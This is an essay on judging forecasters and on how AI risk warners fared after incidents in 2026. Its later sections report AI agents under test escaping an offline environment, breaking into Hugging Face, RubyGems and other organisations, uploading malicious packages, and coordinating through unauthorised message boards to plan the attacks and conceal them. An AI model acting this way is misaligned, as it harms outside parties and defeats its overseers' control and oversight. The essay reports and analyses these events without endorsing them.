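Eleven hand-picked cases cannot show how much any one factor contributed. Even if the five factors (earlier rank, type of claim, a ready remedy, political allies and later predictions) were each yes or no, there would be 32 possible combinations, so most don't occur in the table. Age and personal wishes also make the outcomes harder to interpret, because Born, White and Godley were all past 60 when the crisis came. Nobody knows what these people would have achieved if they had never given a warning. The cases can still disprove a simple rule, because that takes only one counterexample and the table contains several.

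**Earlier rank** mattered most for getting an official post after the crisis. Rajan, White and Born, the only three with an entry in the office column, had all held senior official posts before it. But rank was not enough. Moore lost his job despite being one level below the board, and Godley and Roubini had both worked for governments but did not return to one after 2008.

**The type of claim** made less difference than one might expect to who gained authority. Markopolos had the strongest evidence of anyone in the table, but he received neither an office nor a major award. The type of claim did affect the kind of reward. People who forecast a crash, like Roubini and Burry, could keep making forecasts and stay in the news. Born and Markopolos had pointed to gaps in regulation that legislators could fix.

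**Having a remedy ready for legislators** helped the warner's idea more than the warner. Congress adopted most of what Born and Markopolos wanted in the same 2010 law, when it needed proposals and voters were angry with the banks. White's remedy, higher interest rates, was not adopted because it would have put people out of work. Keen offered no remedy in 2006, and when asked what Australia could do to avoid a recession, he answered, "Unfortunately, almost nothing."

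**Political allies** explain the appointments better than foresight does. Manmohan Singh brought Rajan to Delhi, and Nancy Pelosi put Born on the inquiry. Obama appointed Summers and Gensler, who had argued against Born and been wrong. Such support ends when the allies lose power, as Rajan found after the 2014 Indian election. Qualifications mattered too, since Rajan was well qualified to run a central bank, but so were other economists who did not know the prime minister.

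**Later predictions** had no consistent effect on reputation. Failed forecasts hurt Whitney far more than Roubini or Burry, and Keen's bet gave his critics an easy story to repeat. Summers was wrong about finance in 2005, right about inflation in 2021 and wrong about unemployment in 2022, and senior politicians kept taking his calls throughout.

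## How much credit one correct warning deserves

Failed predictions hurt some warners and not others, so fame is a poor guide to whose next warning to believe. A single correct forecast often reveals little about the forecaster's judgement, and it can even count against the forecaster.

### Why a bold success can be a bad sign

Keohane discussed Roubini's mistakes alongside a study by two business school professors, Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang. In *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010), they built a mathematical model to work out what an accurate forecast of an extreme event implies about a person's forecasts in general.

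Forecasters work from hints, such as a survey or a chat with a manufacturer, and hints are partly noise. Suppose inflation averages 2 percent, and the truth is on average only half as far from 2 percent as a hint suggests. If a hint points to 6 percent, the best forecast is 4 percent. A forecaster who overreacts takes the hint at face value and predicts 6 percent. A careful forecaster would predict 6 percent only after a hint of 10 percent, which almost never comes. So if inflation does reach 6 percent, the person who predicted it is probably someone who overreacts to hints and whose other forecasts are usually too far from the average.

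In NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball*, Fang warns that people who don't understand this may give "forecaster of the year" awards to "a procession of cranks".

This goes further than ordinary *regression to the mean*, the tendency for an unusually good result to be followed by a more average one. We would normally expect a star's next results to still be above average. Gwern notes in *Regression To The Mean Fallacies* that the effect in Denrell and Fang's model is so strong that a spectacular success is evidence of below-average accuracy.

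*Predicting the Next Big Thing* reports in its abstract that the results of two laboratory experiments were consistent with the model. A 2013 interview with Denrell, *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*, summarises the laboratory work: people remember those whose wild bets succeed, but those people are, on average, the worst predictors.

Denrell and Fang also tested the idea on real forecasts. Every six months, the *Wall Street Journal* asked about 50 economists to predict figures such as growth, inflation and unemployment. Using the surveys from July 2002 to July 2005, Denrell and Fang counted how often each economist had correctly predicted an extreme outcome, meaning one at least 20 percent above or below the average forecast. The economists with the best records on extreme outcomes were less accurate across all their forecasts. The economist who got the most extreme outcomes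 right, six of them, missed the actual figures by 41.5 percent on average, compared with 17.4 percent for the others.

Their best-known example is Sung Won Sohn, then chief executive of Hanmi Financial. He visited a California company that could not keep up with demand for its $250 jeans, decided that "there must be money out there", and raised his forecasts of growth and inflation for 2005, though most economists expected both to fall. Sohn was right, and Keohane reported that the newspaper ranked him first that year. In the two previous rankings he had come 43rd and 49th out of 55.

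An unsigned post on Daily Speculations, the website of the speculator Victor Niederhoffer, objected that three years of data were too few and that the correlation of 0.53 between successful extreme forecasts and average error would arise by chance. The second objection is partly right, because anyone who makes many extreme forecasts will have more hits and more misses, which makes some correlation almost inevitable. But the model relies on the same effect, and a listener who counts only the hits will still choose the wrong adviser.

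A bigger limitation is that the surveys covered a few fairly calm years with no recession. Forecasts also counted as "extreme" when they differed only modestly from the average, such as 3 percent inflation when the average forecast was 2.5 percent. Predicting that falling house prices would cause a recession was a different sort of claim, with a chain of reasons that others could examine. Denrell told his interviewer that even two successful bold predictions are "more likely a fluke", but three years of growth and inflation forecasts can't establish that.

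Forecasters who stay close to the average have small errors in most years but large ones in the years that matter most, so we shouldn't simply trust them either. Baker pointed out that in the autumn of 2000, none of the 50 forecasters in the Blue Chip, a leading survey, predicted the 2001 recession. That December, economists in another survey expected growth of 3.3 percent on average, but actual growth was 0.8 percent.

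### Judging forecasts only after a disaster

Journalists usually go back to old forecasts after something terrible has happened. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) lists headlines that show this, including "Dr. Doom" from 2008 and "A seer on banks raises a furor on bonds", about Whitney, from 2011. This habit favours people who always predict extremes, which creates the *forecaster's dilemma*.

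They demonstrated it with a simulation of 10,000 outcomes. Each outcome was the sum of a part that a good forecaster could know and an unpredictable part. The outcomes averaged zero, with a standard deviation of 1, and the knowable part accounted for a third of their variance. The best forecaster always predicted the knowable part, and an uninformed one always predicted zero. The extremist knew as much as the best forecaster but deliberately added 2.5 to every forecast. The table gives each forecaster's *mean absolute error*, the average distance between forecast and outcome, so lower is better.

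| Forecaster | All outcomes | Highest 5 percent of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.64 | 1.35 |
| Uninformed | 0.80 | 2.04 |
| Extremist | 2.51 | 1.16 |

The extremist did best on the highest 5 percent of outcomes, but over all the outcomes the extremist did about four times as badly as the best forecaster and far worse than the forecaster who knew nothing.

The reason is that very high outcomes owe a lot to luck. The highest 5 percent of outcomes averaged about 2.06, but only about a third of that came from the knowable part. The best forecasts in those cases therefore averaged roughly 0.69, about 1.4 too low, although no honest method could have done better. The extremist's forecasts averaged about 3.19, only 1.1 too high.

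The same habit can lead people to punish forecasters who acted reasonably. In 2009 an earthquake killed 309 people in the Italian city of L'Aquila. A court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter in 2012 for failing to warn the public, and sentenced each to six years in prison. Italy's supreme court cleared the scientists in 2015 but upheld a reduced sentence for the official.

When Lerch and colleagues made the outcomes much easier to predict, the best forecaster also scored best on the extreme cases. So the dilemma is worst for events like recessions and earthquakes, where even a good forecaster knows little, and it hardly arises when somebody can show with near certainty what is happening.

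Selecting cases by their forecasts and then checking the outcomes avoids the bias. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (Tichy, 2023) explains this with supermarket sales. If we select the items that sold nothing on a given day, all their forecasts will have been too high, even if the forecaster was good, because nobody can predict sales below zero. We should instead take all the items with a forecast of ten sales and check whether they sold about ten on average.

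For crises, that means taking every year in which someone put the chance of a crisis at 10 percent and checking whether one came in about a tenth of them. This match between stated probabilities and actual frequencies is called *calibration*. Lerch and colleagues also tested scoring methods that give extra weight to extreme events but still count false alarms, and these ranked the best forecaster first again. Both approaches require forecasters to state probabilities, preferably many times. Few of the people who warned of 2008 did, and even for those who did, a single crisis would be too little evidence to test them on.

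### What one alarm reveals

We can still learn something from a short record by asking how likely different kinds of forecaster were to produce it. Imagine two kinds. A discerning forecaster raises the alarm before 50 percent of crises and in 5 percent of calm years. A perpetual pessimist raises it in 90 percent of all years, whatever is coming. You meet a forecaster who is equally likely to be either, and the forecaster correctly warns of a crisis. By Bayes' rule, the chance that you have met the discerning one is:

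0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.9) = about 36 percent

Suppose that, before a warning, there is a 50 percent chance that a forecaster is discerning and a 50 percent chance that they are a pessimist. Because a discerning forecaster misses half of all crises while a pessimist hardly ever misses one, a correct warning is more likely to have come from a pessimist. The correct warning therefore makes the forecaster less credible.

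Calm years are much more informative. The discerning forecaster stays silent in 95 percent of them and the pessimist in only 10 percent. Each calm year without a warning therefore multiplies the odds that a forecaster is discerning by 9.5, and each false alarm divides those odds by 18.

| Record | Chance that the forecaster is discerning |
|---|---|
| One correct alarm | 36 percent |
| One correct alarm and silence in one calm year | 84 percent |
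| One correct alarm and silence in two calm years | 98 percent |
| One correct alarm and one false alarm | 3 percent |

Silence before the crisis counts as much as silence after it, because the order of events makes no difference. This is why Roubini's refusal to join the panic of August 2024 is better evidence of his good judgement than another gloomy forecast would have been.

The example is too simple in one respect, because it would also reward people who never warn of anything. Suppose there is also a complacent kind of forecaster, who raises the alarm in 2 percent of all years, and the three kinds are equally common. Five calm years of silence practically rule out the pessimist, but the chance that the forecaster is discerning is only about 46 percent, because complacent people are silent too. If the forecaster then correctly warns of a crisis, that chance rises to about 96 percent.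 So a correct alarm can be very strong evidence of discernment, as long as the person has a record of not raising it.

The figures are invented, but the principle is general. *Underdogs and One-hit Wonders* (Denrell, Liu and Maslach, 2022) shows that the value of a success as evidence depends on how many times more often good performers succeed than bad ones. If half of the good performers succeed and only 5 percent of the bad ones do, a single success raises the chance that someone is good from 50 percent to 91 percent. A correct crisis warning is much weaker evidence of skill because the worst forecasters give the most warnings.

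The hardest part of checking a forecaster's record is finding the years when they gave no warning. Newspapers report that an economist predicts a crash, but seldom that the same economist had nothing alarming to say. Finding those years means reading everything the economist published.

### Whom people trust

People don't usually do this kind of accounting. Don Moore, then at Carnegie Mellon University, paid volunteers to guess people's weights from photographs. In each of eight rounds, they bought advice from one of four other volunteers after seeing how confident each adviser was, according to Neuroscience Marketing's *Convince with Confidence*. They preferred confident advisers, even those with a poor record. *Being An Expert Doesn’t Make You Look Like An Expert. This Does* (2011) reports Moore's argument that competition can therefore push advisers to exaggerate how sure they are.

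Later experiments complicate this. *Cheap talk and credibility* (Sah, Moore and MacCoun, 2013) found that confidence helped accurate advisers, but that people gave little credibility to advisers who were confident and wrong. *Unconvinced but Persuaded* (Sah and MacCoun, 2011) suggests why the results differ. It argued that people care more about calibration than confidence, but rely on confidence when checking becomes difficult. *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* found that more reflective participants tended to take high confidence as a sign of incompetence, unless the situation seemed to justify it.

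Warnings about financial crises are about as hard to check as any advice, because it may take years to learn whether they came true and the reasoning involves obscure securities. If Sah and MacCoun are right, confidence will influence listeners most in such cases. Whitney's certainty about municipal bonds probably persuaded some investors this way.

Memorable successes can also mislead people. Lifchits, Anderson and colleagues (2021), in *Success stories cause false beliefs about success*, showed participants successful companies whose founders had either all dropped out of college or all graduated, and then asked them to bet on a new company. The examples influenced the bets even though the participants acknowledged that the selection was biased. So reminding people that they have heard only about a famous forecaster's hits may not help much.

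A forecaster can also be in demand without being accurate. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected 82,361 predictions over about 20 years from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. The Journal of Accountancy reported that their forecasts were no more accurate than random guesses. Keohane added that the experts most in demand made bolder and less accurate predictions.

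This could happen because the media seek out bold forecasters, or because success makes forecasters bolder. Keohane mentions evidence that an accurate prediction can lead to overconfidence and then to riskier forecasts. Roubini's early career fits the first explanation better, because he made a bold, mistaken forecast about the dollar before he was famous. Either way, a forecaster's fame doesn't show that anyone has checked their record.

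A short, measured record is more useful than one correct warning. Slate Star Codex's *SSC Journal Club* describes a study of how well people could predict the results of a psychology experiment. Those who did well on the first half of the questions did as well as academic experts on the second half, whatever their qualifications. But that method needs many similar questions with quick answers, and financial crises are too rare to provide them.

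### Warnings that were justified without being likely

All of this treats a warning as a prediction that something will happen, but a warning can be good advice even when the disaster is unlikely. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 billion and would prevent a loss of $100 billion. It is worth buying if the chance of the loss is above 1 percent. Someone who puts the chance at 5 percent should therefore call for the safeguard, even though 19 times out of 20 the disaster would not happen without it. A person who did so in 20 such cases would have given good advice each time, but would score badly if every warning were counted as a prediction of disaster.

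A justified warning therefore differs from an accurate forecast. A warning is justified if, on the evidence available at the time, the chance of harm multiplied by its size exceeds the cost of preventing it. Whether the harm then occurs is mostly luck. If people act on a warning and prevent the disaster, the warning may later look like a false alarm.

This defence applies well to Rajan, who called the chance of a meltdown small and asked only for modest changes to pay. It is weaker for White, because his remedy was higher interest rates, which reduce jobs and growth in every year without a crisis. The more harm a remedy does, the more likely the danger must be to justify it. Much of the quarrel over Born's inquiry was about how much harm new rules would do, rather than how likely the danger was. She thought reporting rules would cost little, while the thirteen bankers Summers cited thought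 they would be ruinous.

This defence is also easy to abuse, because anyone can say that a danger is unlikely but enormous, and no number of calm years will prove them wrong. The warner should at least give a rough probability, say what the remedy would cost, and explain what evidence would lower the estimate. Repeated alarms also do harm, since people stop listening to them.

Even an honest warner of this kind may get too little credit when a crisis comes. Suppose one person puts the chance of a crisis at 5 percent and another puts it at 90 percent. If the crisis happens, that outcome favours the second estimate by 18 to 1, though the first may have been better. To judge which was better, we have to look at each person's reasons or at many of their other forecasts.

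### Which of the financial warnings escape the criticism

Several of the financial warnings were diagnoses of existing problems rather than forecasts, so the people who made them deserve credit whatever happened next. The psychologist Matt Grawitch argues in *Why Expert Predictions So Often Fail* that expertise is mainly useful for diagnosing problems we already face, and that people misunderstand it when they expect prophecy.

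Markopolos's report on Madoff is the clearest case of a correct warning that deserves credit, because it showed that there were too few index options for the strategy Madoff claimed to use. Someone who accused every fund manager in New York of fraud would eventually have been right about one, but would not have had that evidence. Markopolos's accusation against GE was also about the present, but it was more open to doubt because checking it required a forecast of future insurance claims.

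Most of the criticism doesn't apply to Moore and Whitney either, because the regulator's letter to HBOS and Citigroup's own disclosures supported them well before the autumn of 2008. But Whitney's success in analyzing one bank's accounts was little reason to believe her forecasts about hundreds of cities.

Part of Born's warning was that a rule was missing, which would have been true even without a crisis. Only her later claim, that the missing rule made the crisis worse, depends on the evidence from AIG.

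Burry is harder to classify because he both diagnosed which mortgage securities were worst and forecast when they would fail. He earned credit for his reading of mortgage documents, but that credit does not extend to his one-word advice in 2023 to sell shares.

The credit given to Roubini, Keen and Baker is the most open to doubt, because they became known mainly for forecasting the economy. Roubini can at least point to the reasoning in his September 2006 talk, and Baker to his early diagnosis of a housing bubble. Keen's failed forecasts for Australia, however, count against him just as a false alarm does in the invented example.

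## AI risk warners before and after the incidents of 2026

An *AI risk warner* here is a person who said before 2026 that advanced AI could escape human control or cause a catastrophe. Until the summer of 2026, the warning about losing control was mostly a forecast, and listeners could doubt it for the same reasons they had doubted Roubini. Then AI systems under test broke into other organisations' computers without anyone telling them to, and part of the warning now described something that had already happened. Some warners found a larger audience after the break-ins, but so far there is little evidence that they gained power or that the public trusts them more.

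### The break-in at Hugging Face

An *AI agent* is a program that uses an AI model to work through a task in many steps without a person approving each one. In July 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was testing its agents' cybersecurity skills in an environment that should have had no internet connection. The agents escaped and went unnoticed for days before breaking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, according to a column in DT Next, an Indian newspaper. Hugging Face suspected something unusual and reported the attack to the FBI, and it turned out that no human had directed the attack.

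Other disclosures followed. ABC News' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026) reports that Anthropic, the maker of Claude, said within days that three of its models had broken into three outside organisations during tests, and that Meta reported a similar case in early August. The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* puts Anthropic's total at four and adds that OpenAI's agents had attacked a German wiki and RubyGems, a library of code that programmers share. OpenAI called the agents' actions at RubyGems "benign", but the researchers who discovered them said the agents had uploaded about 2,000 malicious packages.

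The first accounts also understated the scale of the Hugging Face attack. In late August METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published an investigation that OpenAI had invited. It described about 1,200 agents that had set up message boards without permission and used them to plan the attack and try to hide it.

### What the incidents confirmed

Warners had said for decades that a machine might pursue a goal by means its makers never approved. ABC News traces the idea to the mathematicians Alan Turing, in 1951, and Norbert Wiener, less than a decade later. The incidents support this warning. Agents at three companies acted outside their authorised scope and harmed third parties, so one firm's bad luck can't explain what happened.

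The incidents did not confirm that AI will take over the world or kill everyone. Ajeya Cotra, who worked on the METR investigation, wrote that the attack "feels like it's more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", as quoted in The Nation. She knows the evidence better than almost anyone, but nobody can measure how close the attack came to a takeover, and the remaining steps might be much harder. She also doubted that the world would get another equally clear *warning shot*, an incident serious enough to show a danger without causing the catastrophe itself.

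Bayes' rule gives a rough idea of how far the incidents should change someone's estimate of the risk. Suppose a person thought there was a 10 percent chance that AI would cause a catastrophe. Suppose also that such break-ins were certain to come first if it would, and had a 50 percent chance of happening if it would not. After the break-ins, that person's estimate should rise to:

0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5) = about 18 percent

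If the break-ins were almost as likely to happen when no catastrophe was coming, they should hardly change the estimate. The investor and podcaster Prakash Narayanan reasons roughly this way in Shapira's *There’s ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050*. He expects far stranger incidents than the one at Hugging Face and still puts the chance of human extinction by 2050 at "literally zero". He argues that competition among many AI systems, each of which somebody has to pay for, will keep any one of them from taking control. An argument about how markets will behave doesn't justify an estimate of zero, but he is right that a break-in fits his view as well as the campaigners'.

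People also disagree about how much protection the agents had to overcome. ABC News reports that people had disabled some guardrails in the OpenAI and Anthropic cases. Hanania (2026), in *What if We’re Already “Solving” Alignment?*, compared this with removing a car's seat belts and airbags and then concluding from crash tests that cars are inherently unsafe. The comparison is fair to customer products, which keep their safeguards. But crash tests take place on a closed track, while these agents damaged a company that was not part of the test.

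Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, goes further and argues that the agents were not properly restricted, so calling them rogue is misleading. He points out that METR's investigation did not cover how effective OpenAI's safeguards were, which leaves open whether the agents got past good security or bad. That gap matters because bad security would weaken the claim that AI will outwit any barrier people build, but strengthen a different warning, that companies racing one another will not build good barriers. The Nation drew roughly that conclusion about OpenAI.

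### Where the warners stood before July 2026

Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued for more than twenty years that an AI much smarter than people would probably kill them. His co-author, Nate Soares, runs a nonprofit devoted to the same danger. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) marked the first anniversary of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with a post of the same name. They recall that the book was an instant bestseller in September 2025, that its admirers ranged from Whoopi Goldberg to Steve Bannon, and that Representative Brad Sherman held it up in Congress in January 2026. They are describing their own success, but these claims are easy to check. Despite the book's success, Soares told the DT Next columnist in May that he was baffled that more journalists weren't writing about the subject.

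Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio had much more authority. They did some of the research on which modern AI depends, and they shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, with Yann LeCun. Hinton left Google in 2023 to talk freely about the dangers of AI, and shared the Nobel prize in physics in 2024. Like Shiller's, his prize was for research, so it gave his warnings weight but was not an endorsement of them. Bengio chaired an international scientific report on AI safety for about thirty governments, a role more like Born's seat on the crisis inquiry than a regulator's job.

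Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected refusing to cost him most of his family's wealth. A year later he and several colleagues published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story of how AI might get out of control. Vice President JD Vance said in May 2025 that he had read it. Nobody of that rank read the warning from Moore, the risk manager at HBOS, while it could still have made a difference.

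Unlike most of the warners, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI build the technology they warn about. In 2023 both signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. They could slow down their own companies, a power no other warner had, but few voters liked them. Veleonis' *America's AI Leaders Built the Case for Scale Before Earning Public Trust* (2026) describes an early May survey in which more people viewed each of eight technology executives negatively than positively.

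Gary Marcus and Timnit Gebru warned of different problems. Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has long argued that language models are unreliable and that companies oversell them. He testified beside Altman at a Senate hearing in 2023. Gebru lost her job at Google in 2020 in a dispute over a paper on the harms of large language models, and then founded her own research institute. She thinks talk of extinction distracts people from harm that AI is already doing. If careless companies caused the break-ins, as Higgins argues, Marcus and Gebru could also say they had been right.

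### Attention

There seems to be no published count of how often the press quoted each of these people before and after July, so the evidence comes from individual cases. The clearest is the DT Next column. Its writer met Soares in May but decided not to write about their conversation, because unemployment and data centres seemed more urgent and extinction seemed premature "at best". In August, after OpenAI's and Anthropic's disclosures, the writer interviewed him again and devoted most of the column to his argument. This is only one journalist, but Soares made the same argument both times, and the writer gave the incidents as the reason for the change.

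Bestseller lists offer weak evidence to the contrary. Yudkowsky and Soares's book was not among the top 15 in hardcover nonfiction or trade paperbacks on the *Publishers Weekly* lists that the Associated Press carried in mid-September 2026. By then the incidents had been in the news for weeks. Sales may still have risen, because such lists rank books for a single week without giving sales figures, and a year-old book seldom returns to them. Yudkowsky and Soares marked the book's anniversary by giving away 1,000 electronic copies.

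The longtime campaigners' argument spread further than their names, and much of the new attention went to people who had not been famous before. Higgins lists some of them, including Marius Hobbhahn, whose company Apollo Research tests AI models, and Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who saw in the agents' messages "a whole emergent AI society". The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote the most widely read account of the attack. In September the best-known warner was Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic and had been little known outside the industry.

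The well-known warners were invited to speak to lawmakers and diplomats. Hinton briefed members of Congress in September and warned them to act before AI became harder to control, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Poll*. On September 23 Altman and Amodei briefed the UN Security Council. Neither audience was new to the subject. Altman and Bengio had testified to the Senate in 2023, and a co-founder of Anthropic had addressed the Security Council that July. The speakers in 2026 were more senior, and their listeners may have been more worried, but the invitations alone don't show that.

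It is a little odd that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic addressed the Council, since their companies' agents had carried out most of the attacks. Soares and Kokotajlo, who had no agents, did not address it. Governments probably listen to the company heads because they need their cooperation, and they would need it whether or not the warnings had come true. There is no comparable before-and-after evidence of change for Bengio or Kokotajlo.

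### Honours, posts and laws

None of the five groups appears to have won a major honour since July for warning of AI risk. It is too early to conclude much from this, although Born received her award within a year of Lehman's failure.

The most important new post went to someone who was not known for warning about AI. On October 4 President Trump chose Jay Clayton, then director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force". Clayton is a lawyer who chaired the SEC from 2017 to 2020. Trump may have wanted an administrator he already trusted, and none of the best-known warners was an obvious candidate under a president who opposed slowing AI down. Obama had likewise put Gensler in charge of the swaps rules, though Gensler had at least changed his mind about them.

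The warners had asked for different remedies. Soares wants an international agreement to slow the technology down. Amodei's plan of September 12 included "embedded evaluators", outsiders who would work inside the companies and check on them, and The Nation complained that most of what he proposed would be voluntary. On September 29 Trump and the heads of six companies, including Amodei's and Altman's, signed a White House accord that calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is also voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

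The accord is therefore much closer to what Amodei, a company head, had suggested than to what the campaigners wanted. He may not have persuaded anyone, since outside auditors are an obvious idea and companies prefer promises to laws. The accord does nothing to slow development, but if the companies keep their word, outsiders will see more of their testing. Such access might have exposed the summer's break-ins sooner.

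Congress had done little by late September, and the House was in recess until November, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. California's law on the safety of the most advanced models dates from September 2025, so the incidents cannot have caused it. The White House did issue an executive order, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence", which is linked in Shapira's *“Superintelligence.com” Founder’s Plan To Get P(Doom) Below 0.01%*. The order's title doesn't suggest that it was meant to slow AI development. Campaigners were still trying to win public support in November, when they called a march for an AI treaty.

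### What the polls measured

Americans were worried about AI in the autumn of 2026. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on September 30, found that 73 percent were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, reported that 64 percent thought AI was developing too fast and only 8 percent too slowly. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most people worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people, but wanted to slow development rather than stop it.

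We can't tell from these figures what the incidents changed, because each comes from a single moment. Answers to the few questions that pollsters had asked before changed little. The Straits Times reported that 39 percent of people in a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on September 20 thought AI was having a negative effect on society, compared with 36 percent in August. NDTV Profit gives the September poll's margin of error as 3 percentage points either way, so the rise could be chance. The August poll also came after OpenAI disclosed the break-in in July, so it isn't a true baseline. Quinnipiac's polls from March and September allow a better comparison. In September, 53 percent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March.

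The Nation cites Pew Research Center surveys in which the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37 percent in 2021 to 52 percent in 2026. But IPS Journal's *Tech's own goal* reports that the share had already reached 52 percent in 2023. If both are right, the rise took place well before the incidents.

Polls on AI don't measure opinion of AI risk warners either, and the surveys that cover people cover almost only company heads. Besides Veleonis and Quinnipiac, TechRadar's *Young people increasingly don't trust AI* gives results from a survey of young Americans, and its *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* gives results from a British one.

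| Date | People asked | Subject | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | 1,566 registered US voters | Opinion of each executive | Amodei 33 points below even, Altman 51 points below | Veleonis |
| Reported in August 2026 | 1,088 Americans aged 18 to 34 | Trust in each executive to act responsibly on AI | 75 percent distrust Amodei, about 70 percent distrust Altman | TechRadar |
| September 2026 | US adults | Trust in the leaders of AI companies | 24 percent have some or a lot, 74 percent have little or none | Quinnipiac University Poll |
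| Reported in October 2026 | British adults | Opinion of AI companies | 59 percent unfavourable | TechRadar |

The poll questions differ too much to show a trend, but the company heads were unpopular before the incidents and remained so afterwards. Amodei has warned about AI more insistently than Altman, but it is not clear that this helped him. He polled better than Altman among registered voters but slightly worse among the young. In August he wrote that the public's negative view of AI was "fundamentally a crisis of trust" with causes going back decades, according to Common Dreams' *Opposition to AI Goes Beyond Data Centers* (2026).

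Pollsters kept asking about company leaders, as YouGov did on November 13 in its daily question, *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders of major AI* (2026). They do not appear to have published any poll on whether people trust Hinton, Bengio, Yudkowsky, Soares or Kokotajlo on AI, so nobody can say whether public trust in them rose or fell.

Answers to two other Quinnipiac questions indirectly suggest whose message people accept. Thirty percent of respondents said AI companies should stop developing powerful systems until somebody can evaluate their safety, which is fairly close to the campaigners' position, and 47 percent said the companies should slow down. But even after a summer of news about agents escaping their tests, 52 percent were more worried about people using AI to do harm, as many of the campaigners' critics are, while 33 percent were more worried about autonomous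 agents.

### Whether the incidents proved the warners right

The warners' most convincing support came from an economist who used to disagree with them. In *It's worse*, Gans (2026) recalled that he had been an optimist in the debate and had argued for waiting for evidence of harm before slowing AI down. After reading the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, he wrote that the moment had come, much faster than he had imagined, and that there were no good options for dealing with it. His change of mind counts for more than agreement from a long-time ally because he had said in advance what would persuade him.

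Others changed their views less. A columnist in Mint who had tried to resist the "cult-like deference" in talk of an AI apocalypse acknowledged that the incidents had started a heated new debate. The Nation was much blunter, telling sceptics on its own side of politics that they had run out of time.

Its targets were people who see warnings of doom as advertising. Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, calls the practice "doom trolling", and the linguist Emily Bender, who sometimes writes with Gebru, argued in 2023 that such warnings make the software sound magically powerful. Gebru compared the Hugging Face story to the Cookie Monster and declined to spend time refuting it. The advertising theory has some basis, since investors kept funding executives who talked about extinction, but it explains the incidents badly. As The Nation points out, outside investigators uncovered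 many of them, and Coxon criticised Anthropic as he was leaving.

The same suspicion applies to Anthropic's share prospectus, in which the company warned investors about "existential" dangers, according to Mint. The warning is not strong evidence for either side, because a company selling shares has legal reasons to list everything that might go wrong, however unlikely.

Marcus was more careful than Gebru. In Marcus (2026), *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*, he objected to Patel's description of the agents as founding "civilizations" and sacrificing themselves. He quoted the neuroscientist Anil Seth, who agreed that the agents had done "unexpectedly bad things" and wanted much better testing. Seth thought that talking about software as if it had feelings drew attention away from OpenAI's lax precautions. His objection does not dispute the main facts of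 the attack, and the danger would remain even if he is right, since a program does not need feelings to break into a computer.

Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, argued that an AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would also be intelligent enough to value it, and that people would have other powerful AI systems on their side. The first argument is the weaker of the two because it assumes that intelligence brings concern for others. The agents in July were capable enough to break into a company but showed no sign of such concern. Lehmann (2026), in *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan*, interviewed another sceptic, who thought the real risks lay elsewhere.

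The most powerful people to reject the warners were in government. Franzen names Trump, House Speaker Mike Johnson and the Department of War among those who dismissed fears of losing control of AI, and Vice President Vance dismissed calls for regulation the same month. Vance had known the argument at least since he read *AI 2027*, so his view was not due to inattention. Trump's stated reason, according to Ortutay and Sanders, was that China would gain an advantage if the United States slowed down. A person can accept everything METR found and still hold that position, much as officials in 1998 could accept that LTCM had been dangerous and still oppose Born's rules.

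### Coxon's resignation and other causes

Some of the alarm in the autumn had causes other than the incidents. Coxon resigned on September 8 and accused Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI do what people intend), then said he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans within ten years above 10 percent. On September 12 Amodei warned that a swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year. Franzen thinks Coxon largely set off this round of alarm.

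The dates suggest that writers, at least, had become worried earlier, because of the incidents alone. The DT Next column appeared in August and Gans's post on August 30. Hanania wrote on September 8, the day Coxon resigned, that "AI doomerism" had been spreading since the Hugging Face attack.

The evidence is less clear for the general public. Franzen cites a Blue Rose Research chart, dated September 9, in which 64 percent of respondents thought it likely that advanced AI would eventually threaten humanity's survival. The Bloomberg journalist Joe Weisenthal described it as a year's worth of changing attitudes in a week. If people answered on September 9, they had at most a day to hear about Coxon and could not have read Amodei's essay. Blue Rose is also aligned with the Democrats, and a Washington think tank had criticised it in March for asking leading questions about AI. In the Reuters/Ipsos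 poll, which covers a longer period, METR's findings, Coxon, Hubinger and Amodei together moved the result by no more than three points between August and late September.

The causes also overlap. Amodei published his plan days after two former Anthropic researchers went public with their fears, and all three spoke out soon after a summer of break-ins. The Hugging Face attack may have led Coxon to resign, or he might have resigned anyway.

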